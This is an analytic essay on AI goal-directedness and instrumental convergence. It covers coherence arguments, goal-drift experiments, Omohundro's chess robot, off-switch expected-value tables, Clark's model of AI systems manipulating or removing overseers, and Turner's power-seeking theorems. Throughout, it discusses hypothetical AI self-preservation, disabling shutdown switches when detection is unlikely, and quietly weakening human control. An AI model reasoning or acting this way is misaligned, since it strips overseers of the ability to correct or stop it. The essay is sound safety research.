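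The usual illustration is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap something for an alternative it prefers. It starts with A and 10 dollars. A trader offers it C for A, and it accepts, leaving it with 9 dollars. It then pays 1 dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. The agent now has A again but only 7 dollars, and the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

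According to the argument, an agent can reliably avoid such losses only by acting as if it were maximizing expected utility. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of something worth 50 contributes 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if by this calculation. One axiom, transitivity, rules out circles like the one above. Another, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If a superintelligent system would correct any inconsistency that people could spot, people should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer. Many writers on AI risk consider such maximizers dangerous because they expect a maximizer to pursue its goal single-mindedly.

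Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that looking like a maximizer means very little. Any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. For any system, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches can be described as maximizing a function that gives it one point per twitch. Over 100 moves it scores 100 points, and any other behavior would score fewer. A similar function can be written for a program that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Neither system pursues a goal in any ordinary sense, and nobody could exploit either one, since it is hard to say what, if anything, it could lose by its own standards. Such a function can be written even for the agent in the money pump. If that agent has preferences over the whole history of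 its trades, and not just over what it ends up holding, then paying 3 dollars to end up with what it started with may be exactly what it prefers.

Shah adds that the twitching robot could in principle be highly intelligent. It might understand the world well but never use that understanding to choose its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. If so, the reason to expect AI to have goals is what people choose to build rather than a theorem about rational choice.

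The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the theorems in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argues that they assume axioms such as completeness and do not prove that an agent who violates those axioms will lose anything. Suppose that an agent cannot rank a seaside holiday against a mountain holiday. It does not value the two equally, because it still could not rank them if the seaside holiday came with 50 dollars less. Such an agent might swap the seaside for the mountains, and then the mountains for the seaside minus 50 dollars, leaving it 50 dollars worse off than if it had kept the original holiday.

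Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the seaside holiday, the agent refuses the same holiday minus 50 dollars and goes to the mountains. It loses nothing, and its preferences are still incomplete. As a side effect, the agent now acts as if it preferred the mountains to the worse seaside offer, which it did not do before. One critic replied that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness, and against other ways of showing that such agents would lose money. Still, the example shows that an agent can avoid a money pump without ranking all its options.

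Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks Shah goes too far. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure toward pursuing goals. This is most plausible for a system that already has some goals, since it would have a reason to remove inconsistencies that kept it from achieving them.

But Grace has also shown how such repairs could fail. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because apples beat bananas, bananas equal oranges, oranges now equal pears, and pears beat apples.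 Grace suspects that useful repairs are more common than useless ones.

Coherence arguments give little reason to expect agency in a system that does not already care about outcomes, but training can make a system care about them. Developers often score a model on results, such as whether its software works, and a model that kept undoing and redoing its work would score badly. Training would then discourage this behavior, though perhaps only in the kinds of tasks it covered.

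### Tools that become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete systems that only give advice. The essay is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one, then lets the user decide whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that a very general AI that worked this way could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

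Gwern first objects that people are slow. Suppose that a stock-trading program and its human supervisor each account for half of the time a decision takes. If the program becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so decisions come about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed. The faster the program gets, the more the firm gains by removing the supervisor. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, humans at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

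The other objection is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose its next experiment will often learn more than one that has to work with whatever data people give it. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions.

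As Gwern acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also leaves out the damage an agent might do while learning. Many of Gwern's examples, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem, involve very little agency in the sense that matters here. A system could make these choices well without having any goal beyond finding the correct answer. The examples show that some choices improve learning, but not that a system learns better if it pursues goals in the wider world.

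The argument about speed is stronger, and it describes how agency could arise without anyone deciding to create it. A company might drop one approval step because it causes delays, and then another, until the AI is running the whole process. The AI might even recommend this. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that a user's resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may put the AI in charge of carrying it out. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the process, but expects the pressure to continue.

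### Weak pseudo-agents

Even if all these pressures are real, they may not produce agents that pursue a goal no matter what. Grace points out that perfect utility maximization would require more computation than any physical system can perform. She uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems, including people, that push toward a goal without being true maximizers. "Weak pseudo-agents" make some outcome much more likely while acting even less like maximizers than people do. For example, they don't look for new ways to bring it about, and they don't alter themselves to pursue it more consistently.

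She describes a household robot that runs on an enormous list of reflexes. For example, if it is in the hallway, it moves north, and if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough of these rules, it might keep a house tidy for years. But it would not think up a new way of tidying if its usual one failed, and nothing would push it to become more coherent unless some of the reflexes led it to change itself.

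Grace argues that customers may not want anything much closer to a maximizer. They want a system that can pursue an objective without constant direction, but not one that pursues a slightly wrong objective with great ingenuity. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. She imagines an AI that acts like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and makes strategic plans, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way.

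Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning about simplicity suggests a limit to this. As a robot's surroundings become more varied, its list of reflexes has to grow, and at some point a general ability to search for solutions becomes simpler than the list. Weak pseudo-agency is therefore more plausible for a robot that tidies one house than for a system that runs a company through a crisis. Grace also pictured a world in which demand was mostly for systems that transform inputs, like the image generator DALL-E. Companies' eagerness to sell agents has made that world less likely, but her main point does not depend on it, since an agent on sale today may still be far from a maximizer.

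### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Experiments can partly answer how much agency current models have. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. The tall-tower task was one of four. In another, the models had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A harder version also required them to build the towers, while the simulation replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The hardest version also hid the blocks' heights, so the models had to measure them first.

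Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full skill, though even they seemed to fall slightly short when taking measurements. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told exactly what to build, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the plan.

In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro used its skills poorly. It measured each of its five blocks only once, although the random error in each measurement was about a tenth of the block's height and averaging four measurements would have halved it. Three of the readings were above 10 centimeters, even though no block in the experiment was taller than that. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it did not, and it built a worse tower than it could have.

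The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. Encouragement had only a moderate effect on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not reach its full ability.

A low score could mean that a model has little drive or that another goal is competing with the assigned one. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurements.

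Other researchers have tested whether models keep a goal over time, which bears more directly on Soares's argument. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents strayed from their usual behavior when they faced competing goals, or after they had pursued a different goal as a means to an end. All the agents drifted more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when the researchers put pressure on them. This seems to be partly because they became more prone to copying patterns in the record of their work as it grew longer.

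A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reported a change. Recent models told to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation were good at keeping to this goal, even under pressure. Soares's argument would predict this, although the goal still came from the instructions. But when the models were given a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it, so their goals still depended heavily on the text they were given.

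*Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that an agent prone to drift might mistake an instrumental goal for its main one. For example, an agent that raised money to pay for a project might keep raising money after the project ended. In this way, an agent could acquire a final goal that nobody had asked for, without any further training.

Behavioral tests like these cannot show whether a model is a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore combines them with an examination of the model's internal activity. The researchers change an agent's surroundings in controlled ways and give it tasks with several goals. They also use probes, small programs that try to read information from the internal activity, to test whether the model carries information about the goal before and after it reasons.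 Such information would be a sign of goal pursuit but not proof, because a model might carry it without using it to choose actions, as Shah's intelligent twitching robot would.

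## The argument that almost any goal leads to self-preservation and resource-seeking

Most instrumental goals are harmless, but a few, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, would help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that advanced AI systems would therefore pursue these goals regardless of what their makers had asked for. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012.

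### Omohundro's chess robot

In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro predicts that a robot whose only goal is to play chess will resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources unless its designers are very careful. He compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Nobody would have programmed these behaviors. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stay on. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic and explained it to his friends.

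The argument goes as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable system chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, keeps the goal and has more resources.
3. Therefore a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal will try to do these things, unless something counteracts the tendency.

Omohundro supports the first step with money-pump reasoning. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he adds that a self-improving system would remove its inconsistencies more thoroughly than evolution does. He recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution had not corrected this mistake because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A system that could inspect its own program could look for such weaknesses before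 anything exposed them. Shah's and Thornley's objections to coherence arguments also apply here, but the chess robot only has to care about future games and understand that it can't play them while it is off, which doesn't require perfectly consistent preferences.

The second step comes from physics, because all computation and construction use space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Omohundro derives four "drives" from this: to use resources efficiently, to survive, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of serving the goal. He welcomed the last drive because he thought it might lead to something like music or poetry. He worried most about the drive to acquire resources. He gave the example of someone who sets out to build a chess machine and finds that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because the resources are in space.

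*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Designers can therefore give a system goals that override these drives, though the system may then do its main job less well. Bostrom considers "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. The chess robot needs no such urge, since it can work out that it will play more chess if it stays switched on.

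The same reasoning suggests that the robot would be hard to correct. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a 2013 post from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, argues that the robot would resist attempts to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions. For instance, a system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products if refusing would be even worse for its original goal.

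### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom lists five things that would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, and qualifies each.

**Self-preservation** helps an agent whose goal extends into the future keep working on that goal, even if the agent doesn't value survival for its own sake. A program that can make exact copies of itself may not need to preserve every copy.

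An agent has reason to **keep its final goals** because if they change, it will probably stop pursuing its current ones. Bostrom thinks this is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a copy or successor with the same goals could pursue them instead. But an agent might change its goals on purpose. For example, it might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals.

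**Cognitive enhancement** usually leads to better decisions, though Bostrom allows exceptions.

**Better technology** lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials. The agent still has to weigh this benefit against the effort and resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it. Bostrom notes that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have had good reasons, because the looms made their skills obsolete.

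**Resources** are useful for building things, running more computers and defending what the agent already has. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to calculate better plans for the planet and to protect it. With advanced technology this might take little effort, since one self-copying spacecraft would be enough to start.

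This last prediction depends on the agent's position. Bostrom is mainly describing a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent that can't gather resources easily may use up more by expanding than it gains, and one that arrives late may find that others have taken everything. Bostrom says the possibility of powerful competitors complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. Today's AI agents depend on people for hardware and electricity, so they are in a very different position from his superintelligence.

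### An off switch in numbers

Whether an AI system has reason to resist being shut down depends heavily on its circumstances, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the system scores 1 if it succeeds at a task and 0 if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.95 if it stays on, but there is a 0.1 probability that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. It can accept this risk or disable the switch, which subtracts 0.01 from its score.

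| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Disable the switch, with no risk of detection | 0.95 − 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Disable the switch, with a 0.2 chance that operators notice and stop the system | 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.01 | 0.75 |

The numbers in the table don't depend on the task. Whether the system was looking for a malaria cure or selling shoes, it would gain 0.085 by disabling the switch if it could do so undetected, which is a simple example of instrumental convergence. But the better choice changes in the last two rows even though the goal stays the same. Disabling the switch stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes about 9%. The incentive can return if the operators become more likely to switch the system off. With a 20% chance of detection, disabling the switch is the better choice again once the probability of shutdown exceeds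 about 21%.

The incentive therefore depends on the situation as well as the goal, and operators control much of the situation. They can improve their monitoring, make the switch harder to reach, or give the system less reason to expect a shutdown.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Instrumental convergence is often treated as one claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three:

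- **Usefulness:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he doubts that the other two claims follow. Money would help with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system might have several goals too. Suppose the system with the off switch counts defying its operators as a loss of 0.1. Disabling the switch undetected is then worth 0.84, less than the 0.855 it gets by complying.

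A defender can reply that the bank example assumes the scruples in dispute. Thorstad grew up among people who taught him not to steal, but under the orthogonality thesis a machine may not care about such things. Mild scruples may also fail when more is at stake. If there were a 0.5 probability that the operators would switch the system off, complying would be worth only 0.475, and the system would leave the switch alone only if it counted defiance as a loss of more than 0.465.

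Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the same distinction to shutdown. Shutdown matters most when an AI system would cause a catastrophe if it kept running, and a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals the system might have. A request to stop also gives the system information. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks.

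A system may do better to let its operators stop it if it treats their decision as evidence of danger. Suppose success is worth 1, complying is worth 0, and disabling the switch would otherwise be worth 0.94. The system takes the operators' decision to stop it as a sign that continuing carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −10. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.94 − 1 = −0.06, so the system does better to comply. This requires the system to care about the disaster and to trust the operators' judgment. Thorstad says that the usefulness of staying on doesn't imply that AI systems will ignore such warnings, so anyone who expects them to must argue for it separately.

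He also argues that pursuing a goal need not lead to catastrophe. Nearly everyone pursues money, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. An AI system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those people would want it to have, but it would not threaten humanity. To be a threat, it would need to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything.

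The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined such a system, which is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumors to test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with that goal, and it answered that it would not, on moral grounds. He argues that a model trained on a broad range of human writing is much less likely to misread an instruction this disastrously than the simple programs usually used to illustrate the problem.

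This is a fair objection to the idea that a highly intelligent AI would take every order literally. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do with access to real laboratories, because the model was only describing its behavior. As Dung argued about superintelligence, a machine can excel at ethics without being motivated to act on it.

Defenders also argue that a system could take resource-seeking to an extreme. According to an article in Skeptic, goals that are not open-ended seem technically difficult to specify, and a capable system with an open-ended goal would give very high priority to gathering as many resources as possible. If so, an ordinary mistake in specifying a goal could be enough to cause this behavior. The argument for catastrophe also may not need a claim about a wide range of agents. Thorstad takes his version from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who claims only that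 *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. One very capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, although people and other AI systems could try to stop it.

Thorstad is right that the argument needs more than the usefulness of power. A defender has to add premises about which goals AI systems will have, how strongly they will hold them and what obstacles they will face. Several researchers have tried to supply some of these premises with mathematical theorems, which Thorstad also disputes.

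### Limits on scope, duration and means

Giving an AI system a smaller goal may not stop it from seeking resources. Bostrom considers a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. If it maximizes expected utility, it could keep using resources to check its count after it has made them, because each check makes it slightly more certain of success. It never has a reason to stop if using resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them.

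A small penalty for each check changes this. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake, each check halves the remaining chance, and each check carries a penalty of 0.001. The first three checks reduce the chance of failure by 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125, all more than the penalty. The fourth would reduce it by only 0.000625, so the system stops after three. Limiting the scope of a goal works much better if the system is also penalized for the resources it uses. Omohundro considered building limits on resource use into a system's goals, but expected the pressure to acquire more to remain.

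Shorter tasks also weaken the incentive. Suppose the task in the off-switch example takes a tenth as long, and the operators are a tenth as likely to interrupt it. Complying is then worth 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, while disabling the switch is worth at most 0.94, so complying is the better choice. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has even less to gain from staying on, if it does not care about future conversations.

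Carissa Cullen, Thornley and their colleagues have tried the more radical approach of training agents to be neutral about how long they run. Such an agent does as well as it can in whatever time it has, without favoring longer runs over shorter ones. Thorstad objects that this could make agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long run, while a neutral agent would choose each half the time and collect 5.5 coins on average. The loss grows as the long run offers more. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in the first place.

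A third kind of limit is on the means a system can use. An essay republished by the Oxford Martin School observed that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had never shown any sign of seeking resources. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) explains this by arguing that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches, so more computing power would not lead it to consider bribing its opponent or guarding its power supply. Jebari and Lundborg said something similar about AlphaZero.

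The objection is correct about Deep Blue, and it shows that Omohundro's robot is more than a strong chess program. The robot must have a model of the world that includes its own off switch, and it must be able to act in that world. The objection is less reassuring about an agent with a web browser and a means of payment, because the developer has already extended its search to the outside world.

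A developer could still forbid such an agent to use certain means. Omohundro warns that a capable system would treat an external barrier as a problem to solve. If designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another system to do the computing it could not do itself. In the off-switch example, a lock that raised the penalty for disabling the switch from 0.01 to 0.10 would reduce the value of disabling it to 0.85, just below the value of complying. The lock would work only until the system became better at picking locks. A prohibition built into the system's goal would be more robust, but it would also have to cover the indirect routes.

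### Human control as a cost

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) restates the argument to account for many of these objections. He describes people's ability to stop an AI system or change its goal as a veto. If a system needs time to achieve its goal and sees interventions only as interference, then, other things being equal, a lower chance of a veto raises its expected success. Clark calls this "an incentive, not a prediction", because the system may have no worthwhile way to reduce the risk of a veto.

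He compares four responses. The system can comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove their control. The gain from any response, compared with complying, is

q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

Here q is the probability that the response works, Δ is the expected loss it then avoids, c is the value given up to carry it out, and p is the probability that it provokes an intervention. The expected loss is d under ordinary oversight and d′ after a provoked intervention. In the off-switch example, d is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. With a 0.2 chance of detection, the gain from disabling the switch is 0.8 × 0.095 − 0.01 − 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.095) = −0.105, which equals 0.75 − 0.855.

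Clark's comparison also includes what people provide. Suppose the system could get rid of its operators without effort or risk, but losing their electricity and repairs would lower its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.85. Complying, which is worth 0.855, would still be slightly better. This reason to comply weakens as systems become more able to look after themselves.

Clark compares AI systems to employees and companies, which also answer to people who can overrule them. Employees and companies almost never remove those people, but they often lobby them, withhold information or become too important to replace. He thinks AI systems might likewise prefer quiet ways of weakening human control.

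Thorstad argues that an AI system might care about human welfare. Clark agrees that a system whose goal requires people to flourish has no reason to wipe them out, but says it could still have a reason to manipulate its overseers so that they never intervene. By his estimate, which he calls an assumption, about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people oversee the most advanced AI, or roughly 2.5 in a million. If the system's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, manipulating so few people would barely reduce the total. This reasoning fails if losing control over how they are governed is itself bad for people, because manipulating the overseers would then harm everyone. Designers would need to include people's informed control in the goal, not just their comfort.

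The incentive can also disappear if the system expects people to correct its mistakes. Suppose the operators never interrupt a run that is going well, but catch four out of five failing runs, fix the error and let the system finish. Complying is then worth 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.99, while disabling the switch is worth 0.94 at best. Clark conjectures that current training tends to produce systems that treat their goals as settled and human intervention as interference. Christiano has argued for the opposite possibility, that a system trained to accept correction would tend to become more willing to accept it. Clark acknowledges that no result so far shows which view is right.

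## What the mathematics of power-seeking shows

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on. Testing that claim mathematically requires a list of possible goals, a way of counting them, and a way of working out what an agent with each goal would do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) supplied all three for agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and most later theorems build on it.

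### A robot with four places to end up

The theorem uses a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent that makes a series of choices. A state is a situation the agent can be in, and an action moves it from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy yields at least as much reward as any other policy.

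Suppose a robot in a hallway sees its operator reach for the off switch. It can wait and be switched off for good, or it can go through a door into a lobby, then enter room A, B or C and stay there. The robot cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so only its end state matters.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the four end states. Being off gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so the robot goes through the door under three quarters of the reward functions. If all four end states are equally likely to carry the highest reward, the robot avoids shutdown with probability 3/4.

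The exact rewards don't matter, as long as one is the highest. If being off is best under a reward function, swapping its reward with room A's makes room A best. Swapping with B or C works too, so every reward function under which shutdown is best has three counterparts under which going through the door is best. Turner and colleagues' proof relies on swaps like these. It doesn't assume that the robot fears death or has any of the animal drives that Zador and LeCun thought people were projecting onto machines.

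Three quarters of the reward functions also favor ending up somewhere other than room A, but that doesn't mean the robot is averse to room A. Turner and colleagues make this point about a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. It will tend not to stay on that spot forever, but it may well pass through it. Shutdown is different because the robot can't pass through it to reach another end state.

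An agent's impatience can change whether it accepts shutdown. Economists and computer scientists model impatience with a discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Suppose being off pays 10 per step from the next step onward, while room A pays 11 per step but takes one step longer to reach. With γ = 0.9, being off is worth 90 and room A is worth 89.1, so the robot accepts shutdown. With γ = 0.99, being off is worth 990 and room A is worth about 1,078, so the robot goes to room A. Turner and colleagues have a result that holds for every discount rate, but it requires a stricter match between the options.

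They also define power. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onward, with later rewards discounted, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power when off is 1/2, the average of a single random number. In the lobby it is 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

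Even optimal agents don't always go where they would have more power. Suppose a traveler can take a road to a junction that leads to three towns, or a shortcut that leads straight to two of them. The junction has a power of 3/4 and the end of the shortcut has a power of 2/3. But if each town is equally likely to be the best destination, a traveler who prefers to arrive sooner takes the shortcut two times out of three. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same figures to show that their theorem is not true by definition.

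Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase right away, because it couldn't undo the damage.

### The symmetry assumption

The general theorem replaces the three rooms with any collection of long-run outcomes. It applies when one collection contains a copy of another, meaning that we can turn every outcome in the smaller collection into one in the larger by swapping some pairs of states and leaving the rest alone. It also requires that no state in either collection's outcomes appear in the agent's other long-run outcomes. A rearrangement of a reward function gives out the same rewards to different states. Under these conditions, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favor the larger collection as favor the smaller.

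The important assumption for predicting a real system's behavior is that every rearrangement counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some than others. Suppose engineers train the robot to let its operators switch it off, so that being off has the highest reward with probability 0.9. The 24 rearrangements still split 18 to 6, but the robot goes through the door only one time in ten. Conversely, if a company rewards deliveries to room A and never rewards shutdown, the robot may avoid shutdown far more than three quarters of the time.

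Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but this is a claim about engineering that doesn't follow from the count.

Thorstad shows how much the result depends on which states are counted. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine end states and the building still has three rooms, nine of the twelve end states that could be best are in Dreamland. By the same reasoning as before, three quarters of reward functions now favor going there. If this were a sound prediction, engineers could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states to its environment.

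A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. That seems right, but then the number of states is not a reliable guide to what the agent will do. The defender could add that the outside world contains many outcomes whose value depends on an agent's goals, whereas one sheep is much like another. This is plausible too, but it is an assumption about what AI systems will care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

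### Decision-makers that are not optimal

No real system finds the best policy for a complicated world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the result depends on retargetability, not optimality. A system is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can change which outcomes it pursues.

Suppose every setting that leads a system to choose shutdown can be rearranged into n settings that lead it to choose something else. The system must be able to have all of these rearranged settings, and they must all be different, even when they come from different original settings. Then at least n times as many settings favor the alternatives as favor shutdown, so the system is at least as likely to choose an alternative as shutdown under at least n ÷ (n + 1) of all settings. The robot has three rooms, so n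 is 3 and the fraction is again 3/4. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that more options would produce a stronger tendency, and this theorem proves it.

The theorem covers some very different ways of choosing. A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough. Suppose the robot accepts any end state worth at least 5, so the 10 and the 6 both qualify. In 12 of the 24 cases, being off is one of the two acceptable states, and the robot chooses it half the time. In the other 12, it always picks a room, so overall it stays on with probability 3/4. A robot that seeks the lowest reward also stays on in 18 of the 24 cases, since the lowest reward is usually in a room too.

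A robot that ignores rewards and picks one of the four end states at random would also stay on three quarters of the time. The theorem is therefore more general than the original, but it also shows that the tendency comes from there being more ways to stay on than to be off, so it isn't limited to intelligent pursuit of a goal.

The prediction of self-preservation also depends on what the settings apply to. It covers agents that care about later outcomes, but not a system that cares only about what it does next. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The character has five possible first moves. Suppose that four of them are fatal. An agent that cares only about which move it makes first will choose a fatal one under four fifths of its reward functions. An agent that cares about where it ends up will survive under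 most of its reward functions, because survival opens up the rest of the temple.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will tend to be more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward can more readily change what the trained agent does. DQN, an early method, couldn't train an agent to leave the first room of the game whatever the reward, so it was not retargetable in this respect. Go-Explore, a later method, explores far more of the game. If the first room contains a key and another room contains a sword, swapping their rewards can make a capable agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect that real-world agents may likewise become able to resist shutdown, and will then tend to do so for most reward functions.

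This step from capability to resistance is less certain than the theorem. Customers want to redirect a system from one task to another, but they don't need its response to the off switch to change with the task. The robot could go to whichever room its owner chose and still always stop when asked. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't apply to systems that aren't retargetable.

### Goals learned in training

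In these theorems, a reward function represents the agent's goal, but a trained model may learn a different goal, like the maze program in Hubinger and colleagues' example that sought red things instead of doors. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the result to learned goals.

The argument begins with the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the goals that would have made the agent's behavior in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, a character runs through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end produced the same behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

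Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown and can no longer reach any state it visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of these new states doesn't change how the agent should have behaved in training. So if a goal is compatible with training, all its rearrangements are too, and the swapping argument works as before. With n suitable alternatives to shutdown, at least n ÷ (n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

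A suitable alternative is a state that the agent can keep revisiting, collecting the reward each time. In this model, unlike Turner and colleagues', being off gives its reward only once. The agent must also be patient enough for its discounted visits to add up to more than 1. If our robot reaches a room on its second step and stays, its visits add up to γ ÷ (1 − γ), which exceeds 1 if γ is above 0.5.

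With γ = 0.9 and the same four rewards, the robot would avoid shutdown in all 24 cases. Even when being off has the reward of 10, it is worth only 9 after one step's discount, while a room that gives 6 per step is worth 48.6. This result also assumes that no reward is negative. If every room had a negative reward, the robot might choose to shut down.

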